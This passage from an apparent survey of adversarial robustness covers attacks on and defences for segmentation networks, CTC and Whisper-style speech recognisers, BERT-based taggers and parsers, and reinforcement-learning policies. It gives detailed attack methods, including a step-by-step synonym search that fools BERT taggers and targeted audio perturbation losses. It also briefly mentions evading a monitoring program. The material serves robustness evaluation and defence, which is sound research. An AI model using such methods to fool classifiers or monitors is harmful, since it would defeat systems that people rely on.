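Adversarial training means attacking the model while it trains and teaching it the correct labels for the altered images. With $k$ attack steps, training takes about $k+1$ times as much compute. A strong attack on segmentation needs many steps, so it is tempting to use fewer.

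DDC-AT, a method Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021, shows how a weak test can make a model look robust. On PASCAL VOC with a budget of 8/255, Gu and colleagues found that a DDC-AT model's mean IoU fell from 75.9% to 28.5% after 10 steps of PGD and to 10.5% after 100. A model with standard training fell to 3.4% after 100 steps, so DDC-AT still seemed to offer some protection. The SEA attack then reduced a DDC-AT model's accuracy to zero at 8/255, and to 0.2% at 2/255. In Rony and colleagues' test of a related DDC-AT network, the median perturbation that changed the predicted labels of 99% of the pixels was 0.78/255 on PASCAL VOC and 0.81/255 on Cityscapes.

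Gu and colleagues trained Cityscapes models on attacks generated with SegPGD instead of ordinary PGD. With three attack steps in training, this raised mean IoU under 100 steps of PGD from 4.0% to 13.0%. With seven, the increase was only from 22.8% to 23.1%. A better loss therefore helps most when compute limits training to a few attack steps. The models were not public, so Croce and colleagues could not test them with SEA, and the figures may overstate their robustness.

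Croce and colleagues got the largest improvement by changing how they initialized the backbone, the part of a segmentation network that extracts image features. The backbone usually comes from a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, but they took theirs from a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training. On PASCAL VOC, with two attack steps and 50 passes through the training data, a model with an ordinary backbone had an accuracy of 2.6% under SEA at 4/255, compared with 86.7% for one with a robust backbone. The model with the ordinary backbone needed 300 passes to reach about the same accuracy as the robust one.

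The model in the table of attacks was trained from the robust start with five attack steps. Its accuracy is 88.6% at 4/255, the budget used in training, but only 28.1% at three times that budget. ADE20K has many more classes and is harder. A model trained on it in the same way has an accuracy of 70.5% and a mean IoU of 31.7% without an attack. These fall to 55.5% and 17.2% at 4/255, and to 26.4% and 4.9% at 8/255.

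*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) finds that models trained on SEA's attacks are more robust on large objects than on small ones.

Croce and colleagues tried training with the losses that make strong attacks and saw no gain over cross-entropy. The gradient of these losses fades on badly wrong pixels, which keeps an attacker from wasting effort on them but also keeps the model from learning to correct them.

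### Attacking a speech recogniser through its alignments

For speech, the task loss is the word error rate, the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Many recognisers train with a surrogate, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). The network splits a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank. An alignment picks one symbol per frame. Merging repeated symbols and then removing blanks turns the alignment into a transcript.

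Different alignments can give the same transcript, so CTC adds them up. If $A(y)$ is the set of alignments that produce transcript $y$,

$$P(y|x) = \sum_{\pi \in A(y)} \prod_t p_t(\pi_t|x), \qquad L_{\text{CTC}}(x,y) = -\log P(y|x).$$

Suppose a recording has two frames. In the first, the probabilities are 0.6 for "a", 0.1 for "b" and 0.3 for a blank. In the second, they are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The transcript "b" can come from "b" twice (0.02), "b" then blank (0.03), or blank then "b" (0.06), so its probability is 0.11. The transcript "a" has probability 0.63.

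An attacker who wants any error raises the CTC loss of the correct transcript. An attacker who wants the output "b" lowers the CTC loss of "b" and doesn't have to choose the frame in which "b" occurs. The gradient weights each alignment by its share of the total probability, so the alignment with a blank followed by "b" gets 55% of the weight. A standard algorithm computes these sums without listing the alignments, because a real recording has too many to list.

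Cisse and colleagues compared Houdini with the CTC loss on 2,620 recordings of people reading aloud. For Houdini, they scored each output by its total probability over alignments, and they used "Forty Two" as the wrong output. The recogniser's word error rate was 12% without an attack. With the smallest budget, the CTC attack raised it to 20%, and Houdini raised it to 2.3 times that, or about 46%.

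They also asked about 100 people to tell altered recordings from originals. The listeners were right 53.7% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers conclude that listeners could not reliably hear the difference. But a slight audible difference remains possible, because each of the 100 recordings had at least nine listeners, and a rate that high would be somewhat unusual by chance across 900 or more independent answers.

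The researchers played altered recordings to a phone running Google Voice, which they had not used to design the attack. It transcribed "Her bearing was graceful and animated" as "Mary was grateful then admitted". They give only a few such examples and no error rate.

Making the recogniser output a chosen sentence was much harder. The attack came close only when the target sounded like the original. When the target was very different, the recogniser made mistakes but did not produce the chosen sentence.

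Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, overcame this limit on DeepSpeech, a recogniser trained with CTC. For a target phrase $t$, their attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, L_{\text{CTC}}(x+\delta,\, t)$$

under a limit on the loudness of $\delta$. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit and continues from there. They report success for every target they tried, whether or not it sounded like the original.

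Carlini and Wagner also found that some of the optimisation is wasted, as in segmentation attacks. The CTC loss keeps falling as characters become more certain, even after the recogniser outputs them. In a second stage, they therefore fix the alignment found in the first and use a loss that drops to zero for each frame once the target symbol has the highest score, which allows a quieter perturbation. The altered files worked when the recogniser read them directly, but not when they were played through a loudspeaker into a microphone.

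Some newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, don't use CTC. They write the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the recording and the tokens so far. There are no alignments to sum over, and a natural loss for a targeted attack is

$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \,|\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1},\, x+\delta).$$

Each term assumes that the recogniser has already produced the earlier target tokens. If the first token comes out wrong, the rest may too, even if the attack has made every later token likely under that assumption. An attacker may therefore need to give the first tokens more weight than the plain sum does.

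## Attacking taggers and parsers by changing text

An attacker can add a sound to a recording that is too faint to notice, but can't replace a word with another that differs so slightly. A neural tagger or parser converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a step along the gradient almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any word's embedding. Moving to the nearest real word can undo the gain, because that word may lie in a different direction from the gradient.

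Attackers therefore search through real words and test their effect on the model. Trying every combination would take too long. With 50 possible replacements for each word, there are more than 142 million ways to replace three words in a 20-word sentence. A greedy search, which settles one word at a time, needs about 170 queries: 20 to find the words that matter most and 50 for each of the three replacements.

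### Keeping the correct output the same

An attacker can replace most words in a film review with synonyms without changing the correct answer for a sentiment classifier. A tagger's correct output changes more easily, as when "Anna" replaced "Siemens" in the earlier example. *Attack Named Entity Recognition by Entity Boundary Interference* (Yang, Wu and Zhao, 2023) shows an attack that changed "the 2000 Sydney Paralympics" to "the 2000 soccer Paralympics", which no longer names a place.

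An attack that leaves names unchanged can still change what they refer to. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2023), in *Context-aware Adversarial Attack on Named Entity Recognition*, give an example in which "Wilson" is a company because the next word is "rackets". If an attacker replaces "rackets" with "guidance", "Wilson" becomes a person.

The task determines what an altered sentence must keep from the original. A semantic parser turns a sentence into a logical form, such as a database query, so *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires the altered sentence to have exactly the same meaning. For a dependency parser, only the grammar has to stay the same, so an attack can change "Show flights to Boston" to "Show flights to Denver", which has the same parse tree but a different query. Rewriting "He gave her a book" as "He gave a book to her" changes the tree,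 even though the meaning stays the same.

Even a few invalid replacements can distort the result, because the attacker searches for anything that looks like an error. Suppose 2% of replacements change the correct tags, and a perfect tagger always outputs the new correct tags. An attacker who tries 50 replacements has a 64% chance of finding at least one that changes the correct tags, and will then report a success even though the tagger made no mistake.

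### The search, step by step

Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021), in *Breaking BERT*, adapted a search designed for text classifiers to named entity recognition. Their victims are taggers built on BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. The attacker doesn't need the weights but does need the tagger's score for each tag. To attack the words around one name, the attacker proceeds as follows:

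1. Delete each word outside the names in turn and measure how much this hurts the tagging of the target name. Skip very common words such as "the".
2. Take the word with the largest effect and collect up to 50 synonyms, using word embeddings adjusted to separate synonyms from opposites.
3. Discard synonyms with a different part of speech, and those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much according to a separate language model.
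4. If any remaining synonym makes the tagger mislabel the entire name, choose the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise, choose the one that does the most damage.
5. Move on to the next word, until the tagger has mislabelled the entire name or no words are left.

For step 1, let $F_y(X)$ be the tagger's score for the correct tag $y$ in sentence $X$, and let $X_{-w}$ be the sentence without word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

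$$I_w = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{-w}).$$

If the deletion makes the tagger switch to a wrong tag, the attacker adds the rise in that tag's score to the importance. For a name of several words, the attacker sums the importance for each word.

For example, a tagger might score "Republic" in the sentence "The Republic of China bought flowers" at 5 for B-LOC and 1 for O. Without "flowers", the B-LOC score falls to 4.4 and the tag stays correct, so the importance of "flowers" is 0.6. Without "bought", the B-LOC score falls to 2 and the O score rises to 3. The tag is now wrong, so the importance of "bought" is $(5-2)+(3-1)=5$, and the attacker starts with "bought".

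In Dirkson and colleagues' version of this example, replacing "bought" with "purchased" changes the tags like this:

| Verb | The | Republic | of | China | (verb) | flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bought | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC | O | O |
| purchased | O | O | O | B-LOC | O | O |

They call this a partial success because the tagger still labels "China" as part of a place name. Entity F1 is stricter and falls from 100% to 0% for this sentence.

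### Changing the words around a name

The taggers in this research date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores do not measure the large language models that people can now prompt to tag text. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, mention that ChatGPT struggled with such tasks, but they were referring to its ordinary accuracy in 2023. An attacker who sees only a model's finished tags would also need a different way to rank words, such as counting how many tags change when a word is removed.

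Dirkson and colleagues attacked every name that BERT had recognised correctly in about 500 sentences from each of four datasets. On CoNLL-2003, the attack made BERT mislabel 36.3% of these names completely and another 51.0% partly. On W-NUT 2017, a set of online discussions with many unusual names, the figures were 42.2% and 51.6%. On both datasets, replacing one word was enough in more than three quarters of cases. The replaced words were mostly within two words of the name and were often verbs. Rare synonyms, such as "salubrious" for "healthy", worked well.

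Some of these successes may not be valid. The synonyms for "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "paddled". The attack also replaced "vie" in "to vie for top UN post" with "existence", because *vie* is French for "life". Two people with a background in linguistics rated the grammar of CoNLL-2003 sentences on a five-point scale. Their average ratings fell from 3.51 to 3.05 and from 4.34 to 3.68 after the attack. They rated only the grammar, so nobody checked how often the attack had changed the correct tags.

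It is not clear how much the ranking in step 1 helps. Without it, the share of names that BERT mislabelled completely fell from 37.3% to 9.5%. That is a surprisingly large drop for a change in order, since the search tries every word if necessary. Chen and colleagues compared five ways of choosing words, including grammatical links to the name and gradients from BERT. Replacing five words per sentence lowered F1 by 10% to 20%. Random choice and gradients were the two most effective methods, but random choice changed the sentences' meaning more.

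Chen and colleagues also compared synonyms from a dictionary with replacements proposed by a language model. The synonyms kept the meaning slightly closer to the original but did little damage, while the language model's words did much more. Some of that extra damage may come from changes to the correct labels, because the language model chooses words that fit the sentence, and "guidance" fits after "Wilson" as well as "rackets" does.

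### Changing the name itself

An attacker can also keep the context and replace the name with another of the same type. This can make a sentence false without making the tags wrong. For example, "Tokyo is the capital of China" is false, but "China" should still be tagged as a place.

Dirkson and colleagues drew 50 random replacements for each name from the same dataset, discarded those that changed the sentence's meaning too much, and counted the attack as successful if any of the rest fooled BERT. It succeeded for 97.5% of names in CoNLL-2003, 89.5% in W-NUT 2017 and more than 99% in two biomedical datasets. They conclude that BERT cannot recognise names from context alone. But with 50 attempts, an attack can succeed this often even if the tagger is rarely fooled by any one replacement. If each replacement had an independent 7% chance of fooling it, at least one of the 50 would work 97%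 of the time.

Srinivasan and Vajjala instead gave each name one random replacement by shuffling names of the same type within the test set. They also used a language model to replace up to three other words per sentence. The table shows F1 for one tagger in each language. The Hindi test set comes from a harder collection that includes search queries.

| Change | English | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
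| None | 91% | 83% | 62% |
| Names shuffled | 87% | 80% | 55% |
| Other words replaced | 84% | 78% | 52% |
| Both | 82% | 75% | 48% |

In all three languages, shuffling the names did less damage than replacing other words. On W-NUT 2017, shuffling raised F1 from 60% to 63%.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *RockNER* because they chose harder names. They looked up each name in the database Wikidata and collected others from the same narrow class, so that another big city, such as Bari, could replace Beijing. They kept only names that the tested taggers got wrong on their own, then picked one at random for each sentence. They made names for people by combining first, middle and last names at random. They also changed the words around the names, replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th for that position, and chose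 versions that lowered the weakest tagger's score.

| Tagger | Original F1 | Context changed | Names changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 84.6% | 77.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% |
| spaCy | 87.3% | 81.8% | 43.9% | 40.1% |
| BERT | 90.6% | 85.8% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| RoBERTa | 92.4% | 87.2% | 63.4% | 58.5% |

The context changes look weaker here than in Dirkson and colleagues' study, partly because the attacker searched for sentences that would fool the recurrent network and then reused them on the other taggers. The two kinds of change also exposed different weaknesses, since RoBERTa almost never missed the same name in both tests.

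### Is a rare name an attack?

A tagger that fails on a name it has never seen may simply generalise badly. In the original test data for *RockNER*, 76% of the words in the names of countries, cities and states had appeared in the tagger's training data, compared with only 17% in the altered data. The same problem could arise without an attacker, for example when a newspaper starts to cover a new region.

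The difference is how the tester picks the names. Shuffling does not depend on the tagger's answers, so it measures generalisation. Keeping the best of 50 replacements is an attack, because the choice depends on the victim's mistakes. *RockNER* falls between the two. Lin and colleagues removed names that the taggers could recognise in isolation, but did not search for the worst name in each sentence. The fall from 92.4% to 63.4% is therefore neither the expected loss on new names nor the worst case.

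The threat model also determines which words an attacker can change. An attacker naming a product can try many names and keep the one that best evades a monitoring program, but one who wants to hide an existing company from the same program cannot rename it and can change only the words around its name.

Names of the same type are not always interchangeable. In one of Srinivasan and Vajjala's examples, "the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes" becomes "the second costly blunder by Hyderabad". The tagger changes its answer from a place to an organisation, which they count as an error, although Hyderabad could be a sports club here, and therefore an organisation. When they changed both names and context in a test of an English tagger, F1 fell by 9% if the type had to be correct, but by only 3% if the tagger just had to find where each name started and stopped. Most of the loss therefore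 came from errors in type, where such ambiguity matters most.

### Repeating part of a name

Yang and colleagues tried to keep the correct labels unchanged by altering the text as little as possible. Their attack inserts one word, the first or last word of a name already in the sentence. It places this word more than two words away from any name so that it does not become part of one. For example, when they inserted "Fischer" at the beginning of a sentence about Paul Fischer, the tagger no longer recognised "Paul Fischer" as a person.

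The attack succeeds if the insertion changes any tag outside a small area around the inserted word. It also succeeds if the inserted word's tag depends on the original name. The attacker tests this by hiding the name and checking whether the tag changes. In another example, the tagger labelled an inserted "South" as a place, but stopped doing so once the attacker hid "South Korea".

The attack succeeded against RoBERTa on 92% and 87% of sentences in two Chinese datasets and on 67% in one English dataset. On the English version of OntoNotes, it succeeded on 70%, while the context and name changes from *RockNER* succeeded on only 17%.

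However, most of the English successes do not show that the tagger lost a name. On OntoNotes, 17% of names could change a tag elsewhere in the sentence, while 53% could affect the tag of the inserted word. The second result shows that the tagger connects the two words, but a reader might also interpret a stray "South" differently after seeing "South Korea". The method compares the new tags with the tagger's earlier output rather than the correct tags, so it counts a corrected mistake as a success. A tester who wants to measure harm should report lost names separately.

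### Attacking a parser without changing the tree

In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Neural Network-based Dependency Parsing Models*, Zheng, Zeng and colleagues (2020) allowed a sentence's meaning to change but tried to preserve its grammar. They used BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original word. They did not replace pronouns, articles, conjunctions or numerals. In one sentence about "the futures and stock markets", replacing "stock" with "exchange" made the parser assign four wrong heads.

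The black-box version ranks words by replacing each with an "unknown" symbol and counting the wrong heads. The white-box version combines a gradient with a search. Let $s(j,m)$ be the parser's score for word $j$ as the head of word $m$, and let $h_m$ be the correct head. The attacker tries to lower

$$F = \sum_m \max\Big[s(h_m,m) - \max_{j \ne h_m} s(j,m),\; -\epsilon\Big].$$

Each term is the score of the correct head minus that of the highest-scoring incorrect head. Once the incorrect head's score is higher by $\epsilon$, the term stops falling, so the attacker gains nothing by widening the gap for that word. The masked losses for segmentation work on the same principle.

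The attacker picks the word $i$ whose embedding $e_i$ has the largest gradient and moves that embedding a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers $F$:

$$e_i - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{e_i} F}{\|\nabla_{e_i} F\|}.$$

The attack replaces the original word with the permitted candidate closest to this point. The gradient gives the direction, and the list of candidates ensures that the result is a real word.

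Replacing up to 15% of the words reduced a parser's accuracy in choosing heads from 95.5% to 88.7% in the black-box attack and 80.4% in the white-box attack. The attacks caused new errors in 51% and 77% of sentences, respectively. A version of the parser that also received part-of-speech tags did slightly better, at 89.9% and 83.8%. The attacker had to keep each word's part of speech, so the attack could hardly change the information this parser got from the tags.

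Three researchers who work on parsing checked 100 altered sentences from each attack. By majority vote, they judged that 75% of the black-box sentences and 80% of the white-box ones had kept their structure. If the parser's "errors" included all the sentences with changed structures, the true success rates could be as low as 26% and 57%.

Zheng and colleagues also changed up to three words in one phrase to cause an error in another phrase at least one word away. This worked for 29% of suitable sentences in the white-box setting and 22% in the black-box setting. They allowed any word as a replacement, so the altered phrase could be nonsense. The test therefore shows that errors can spread through a parse tree, but not that a natural sentence would cause them.

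### How stricter rules change the result

Wang, Che and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look into the Robustness of Neural Dependency Parsers*, compared their attack with Zheng and colleagues' black-box attack. In a sentence about someone "heaping scorn on the witnesses for exercising the Fifth", the earlier attack replaced "witnesses" with "dollars" and "Fifth" with "grand". Both replacements are nouns, but it is hard to say what the new sentence means or how to parse it. Wang and colleagues' attack changed only "witnesses", to "eyewitnesses".

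They collected candidates from BERT, word embeddings and two dictionaries, then applied four filters. The last filter removes words that greatly increase the sentence's perplexity, which measures how improbable the sentence is under the language model GPT-2. The table shows the effect of adding each filter. The original test sentences had an average perplexity of 128.

| Filters | Sentences with new errors | Correct heads | Perplexity |
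|---|---|---|---|
| Same part of speech | 89% | 72.2% | 326 |
| + similar meaning | 75% | 79.9% | 287 |
| + grammar checker | 71% | 81.5% | 255 |
| + GPT-2 perplexity | 44% | 89.0% | 140 |

With all four filters, 85% of the sentences kept their structure, compared with 75% in the earlier attack. Raters found the new sentences more fluent in 80% of comparisons. Fewer than 2% of BERT's suggestions passed the filters.

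Half of the apparent successes disappeared under the stricter rules, but some of these were valid, because GPT-2 also assigns low probability to rare words that fit the sentence. The 44% is therefore the attack's success rate under one set of rules, not the parser's true failure rate. Rare words also account for some of the remaining successes. On a related test, the success rate fell from 55.3% of sentences to 45.5% when the attacker could only use words from the parser's training data.

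Whether an altered sentence caused an error often depended on the parser. The attack succeeded on 46% of sentences against a parser that used RoBERTa. The same sentences caused errors 40% of the time on a copy trained from a different random start, but only 26% to 30% of the time on parsers with other embeddings.

### Using other parsers as judges

These attacks replace words one for one, so the tester can compare the new parse with the original sentence's correct tree. Han and colleagues rewrite whole sentences, so they rely on agreement between two reference parsers instead. They also use this agreement to train the attacker.

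The attacker is a sentence generator. It first learns to reconstruct sentences from damaged versions, so its initial rewrites are close to the original. It then learns by reinforcement learning to write versions that earn high rewards. Training requires the victim's output but not its weights. Once trained, the generator rewrites sentences without querying the victim.

The reward has three parts. One measures fluency with GPT-2, another compares the meaning with the original, and the third measures disagreement between the parsers. Let $f(A,B)$ be the share of words to which parsers $A$ and $B$ give the same head. For victim $A$ and references $B$ and $C$, the third part is

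$$s_p = -f(A,B) - f(A,C) + f(B,C).$$

(The paper calls $f$ a measure of difference, but the signs only make sense if it measures agreement.)

Suppose a rewritten sentence has ten words. If all three parsers agree, the score is $-1-1+1=-1$. If the victim gets three heads wrong and both references are correct, the score rises to $-0.7-0.7+1=-0.4$, as intended. Now suppose the victim is correct and each reference makes two mistakes, on different words. The references agree on only six words, so their mistakes cancel out in the score, which stays at $-0.8-0.8+0.6=-1$, and the generator gains nothing.

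But if both references make the same three mistakes and the victim is correct, the score is again −0.4. The generator gets the same score for fooling both references as for fooling the victim, so it will learn to write sentences that fool the references if they are easy to find. Han and colleagues therefore chose parsers with different designs. But all three were trained on the same newspaper sentences, so they may still share some mistakes on unusual text.

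The choice of references mattered. When both references had the victim's design, human judges found that the victim had assigned the wrong head to 11.4% of words, compared with 18.3% for the original pair. When the two references shared a design that differed from the victim's, the figure was 13.6% and the sentences were less fluent.

Han and colleagues used the same method on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. In one case, the generator turned "Stocks kept falling" into "But stocks went falling", and the victim tagged "But" as a proper noun instead of a conjunction. Measured against the references, the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 45.7% to 89.0%. But when people checked 50 of the rewritten sentences, they found errors in only 52%.

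The references were even less reliable for a simpler attack that used the gradient to choose replacement words. By their count, 71.6% of its sentences caused errors, while people found errors in 16%. The samples differ, because the automatic count leaves out sentences on which the references disagree. Still, the references alone would make the simple attack look nearly as strong as the generator, although by human judgement it caused errors in less than a third as many sentences.

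### What retraining recovers

The usual defence is to add altered sentences to the training data. An early paper, *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017), reports that adversarial training made taggers more accurate on rare words and on the neighbours of unseen words. More accurate tags can also help parsers that use them as input.

Zheng and colleagues produced extra sentences for their parser by altering half of the training data with one of their two attacks. The benefit depended on which attack they used. The table gives the share of correct heads.

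| Training data | No attack | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.5% | 88.7% | 80.4% |
| With black-box examples | 95.6% | 90.0% | 80.8% |
| With white-box examples | 95.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% |

Training on the weaker attack gave almost no protection against the stronger one. Testing with only the black-box attack would have shown no difference between the two defended parsers.

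Wang and colleagues altered the entire training set with their stricter method. After retraining, the success rate of their attack on the RoBERTa parser fell from 46.1% to 29.5%, while the share of correct heads on ordinary text hardly changed (97.1% before and 97.0% after). They do not say whether they searched for new attacks on the retrained parser or reused the old sentences. Averaging the predictions of four parsers with different embeddings lowered the success rate only to 41.5%, but this defence does not require knowing the attack in advance.

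Han and colleagues added 2,000 rewritten sentences and raised the share of correct heads on ordinary text from 95.42% to 95.63%. Robustness barely improved, as the share of attacked sentences in which people found an error fell from 72% to 70%, a difference of one sentence in a sample of 50. The researchers call this drop highly significant, but one sentence is too small a difference to support that claim.

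For named entity recognition, Lin and colleagues tried three simple ways to vary the training data. The best one replaced the letters in names with random ones, which forces the tagger to rely more on context. It raised RoBERTa's F1 from 63.4% to 66.3% on sentences with new names, and from 58.5% to 60.0% on sentences with both kinds of change. The tagger still did not recover most of the 34 points it lost to the full attack. Another method, joining halves of different sentences, made the tagger less robust.

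Srinivasan and Vajjala report larger gains. Retraining with altered sentences raised F1 under their combined attack from 82% to 87% in English, from 75% to 85% in German and from 48% to 58% in Hindi. It also raised F1 on the original test set by 6 points in German and 8 in Hindi. But the researchers made the altered sentences from the test set and used 60% of them for training, so the retrained taggers had already seen many of the names and much of the wording they were tested on. In a fair test, the extra training sentences would come from the training set.

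Retraining a tagger to resist an attack can also make it worse on ordinary sentences. Yang and colleagues added sentences with repeated name parts to the training data of an English BERT tagger and marked each inserted word as outside any name. Their attack's success rate fell only from 73.2% to 68.6%, while F1 on ordinary sentences fell from about 89% to 75.4%. Randomly hiding the first and last words of names during training worked better. With a 30% chance of hiding each word, the success rate fell to 63.7% and F1 stayed at 88.8%. But in Chinese, the same setting slightly raised the success rate, from 85.5% to 87.1%.

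## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations

Adding attacked sentences to the training data makes some taggers and parsers more robust. A policy can be trained similarly, by altering its observations while it learns. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents this way, using a critic attack on half of the training steps. These agents had much lower nominal returns than agents trained without attacks: 174 compared with 3,168 in Hopper, −11 compared with 4,620 in Walker2d, and 234 compared with 5,271 in Humanoid.

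DQN agents trained under attack on half of the frames still learned to play Atari games, but they did not become robust. In Pong, such an agent scored 10 without an attack, down from 21, and still lost every point under PGD.

### Why attacks during training can stop learning

A classifier that mislabels an altered image during training still receives the correct label and can learn from it, but an agent receives only the reward for its own actions. An attack can keep the agent from reaching any state where it would earn a reward.

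Suppose a half-trained robot has to cross a bridge in ten steps, and any mistake ends the episode. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, it crosses in $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of episodes. If an attack lowers its accuracy to 40%, it crosses about once in 10,000 episodes and has almost no successes to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar bridge to argue that some attacks leave no policy that can solve the task, so more training would not help.

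The collapse in Hopper was not inevitable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, again training against a critic attack, their typical agent reached a nominal return of 2,755. But the strongest attack reduced this to 291, less than the 636 that an undefended agent kept under attack. The critic attack is weak against PPO agents, so training against it does little to prepare an agent for stronger attacks.

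### Penalising changes in the action

Another approach is to leave the training episodes alone and penalise the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. An attacker who cannot change the actions cannot reduce the return. To make this precise, let $D$ be the largest change in the action probabilities that the attacker can cause in any state:

$$D = \max_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|\hat{s})\big|.$$

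This measure is the total variation distance. If a robot turns left with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.7 on the altered one, and otherwise turns right, the distance is 0.2.

Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward. The discounts $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no action-value can exceed $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in size. One altered observation therefore lowers the expected action-value by at most

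$$\sum_a \big(\pi(a|s)-\pi(a|\hat{s})\big)\,Q^\pi(s,a) \le 2D\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The attacker can cause such a loss at every step. Adding up the discounted losses brings in another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$V^\pi(s)-V_{\min}(s) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D.$$

The 2020 paper gives a slightly smaller constant, $2\big(1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big)R_{\max}$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to a missing factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in one term. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. They also prove a version that replaces the largest distance with the average distance over the states the unattacked policy visits, which is closer to what training programs compute.

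The bound is too loose to guarantee much. At $\gamma = 0.99$, every return lies between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound of $20{,}000R_{\max}D$ is below that only if $D$ is less than 0.01. For the robot with a distance of 0.2, the bound is $4{,}000R_{\max}$, 20 times the largest possible loss. To guarantee a loss of no more than $10R_{\max}$, $D$ would have to be at most 0.0005. The bound is a reason to penalise changes in the action, but only experiments can show whether the penalty works.

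For PPO, Zhang and colleagues penalise the KL divergence, which is easier to compute and also limits the total variation distance. With $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as in the action difference attack, the training loss gains the term

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. That attack looks for the same maximum, but here the altered observation only enters the loss. The agent still acts on the true observation, so it can explore and earn rewards as usual.

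Noisy gradient steps can approximate the maximum penalty over the allowed observations, but they may miss the worst observation. Convex relaxation instead computes an upper bound that holds for every allowed observation, and training penalises that bound. For a DQN agent, the penalty applies when an altered observation brings another action's value close to or above that of the preferred action.

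The robot one metre from the cliff shows the benefit and the drawback of this state-adversarial (SA) penalty. When its speed of retreat was $3-s$, where $s$ is its distance from the edge, the attacker could lower the value from 9 to 8. Under the flatter policy $2.2-0.2s$, the robot still retreats at speed 2 from one metre when it isn't attacked, and the attacker can lower the value only to 8.8. But at the edge, where speed matters most, the robot retreats at 2.2 instead of 3.

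The table shows the 2020 results for PPO. In each cell, the first number is the average return without an attack and the second is the lowest average under five attacks.

| Task | No defence | Attacks on half the training steps | SA penalty, noisy gradients | SA penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
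| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

In Humanoid, the penalty raised the return even without an attack. PPO results vary a lot between training runs, so the researchers trained at least 15 agents for each setting. Most agents trained with the penalty withstood attacks better than those trained without it.

The penalty also worked with other training algorithms. Without it, the inverted-pendulum agent's reward fell to 92 under attack. With it, the reward stayed at the full 1,000 when the agent was trained using convex relaxation, but was only 423 using noisy gradients. In Pong, a DQN agent trained with the penalty still scored 21 under PGD. In RoadRunner, the score of a DQN agent trained with the penalty fell from 34,032 to 20,402, while that of an agent trained under attack fell from 22,944 to 14.

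Stronger attacks later reduced some of these gains. PA-AD, for example, brought an Ant agent trained with this penalty down to a negative return.

### Training on the worst the attacker could do

The SA penalty treats all large changes in the action alike, including those that cost no reward. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL, which takes the cost of each change into account. It combines the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

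$$\kappa L_{\text{nominal}} + (1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}.$$

To compute the adversarial loss, RADIAL passes a range of possible values through each layer of the network instead of a single number. The result is a lower bound $\underline{Q}$ and an upper bound $\overline{Q}$ on each action-value under any allowed perturbation. For a DQN agent that takes action $a$ in some state, the loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_y d_y \max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(y)-\underline{Q}(a)+\tfrac{1}{2}d_y\big), \qquad d_y = \max\big(0,\,Q(a)-Q(y)\big).$$

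Suppose the chosen action has a value of 5 and a lower bound of 4. An alternative with a value of 4.9 and an upper bound of 5.9 could overtake it, but the switch would do little harm and adds only $0.1 \times 1.95 \approx 0.2$ to the loss. An alternative with a value of 1 and an upper bound of 4.5 adds $4 \times 2.5 = 10$. Training therefore focuses on preventing the more harmful mistake.

That formula does not work for continuous actions. For PPO, RADIAL instead computes the usual loss as if the attacker had made every better-than-average action as unlikely as possible and every worse-than-average action as likely as possible.

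RADIAL looks at one step at a time. WocaR-RL, a 2022 method by Liang, Sun and colleagues, also considers later attacks. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the method trains a second critic that assumes the attacker will keep interfering:

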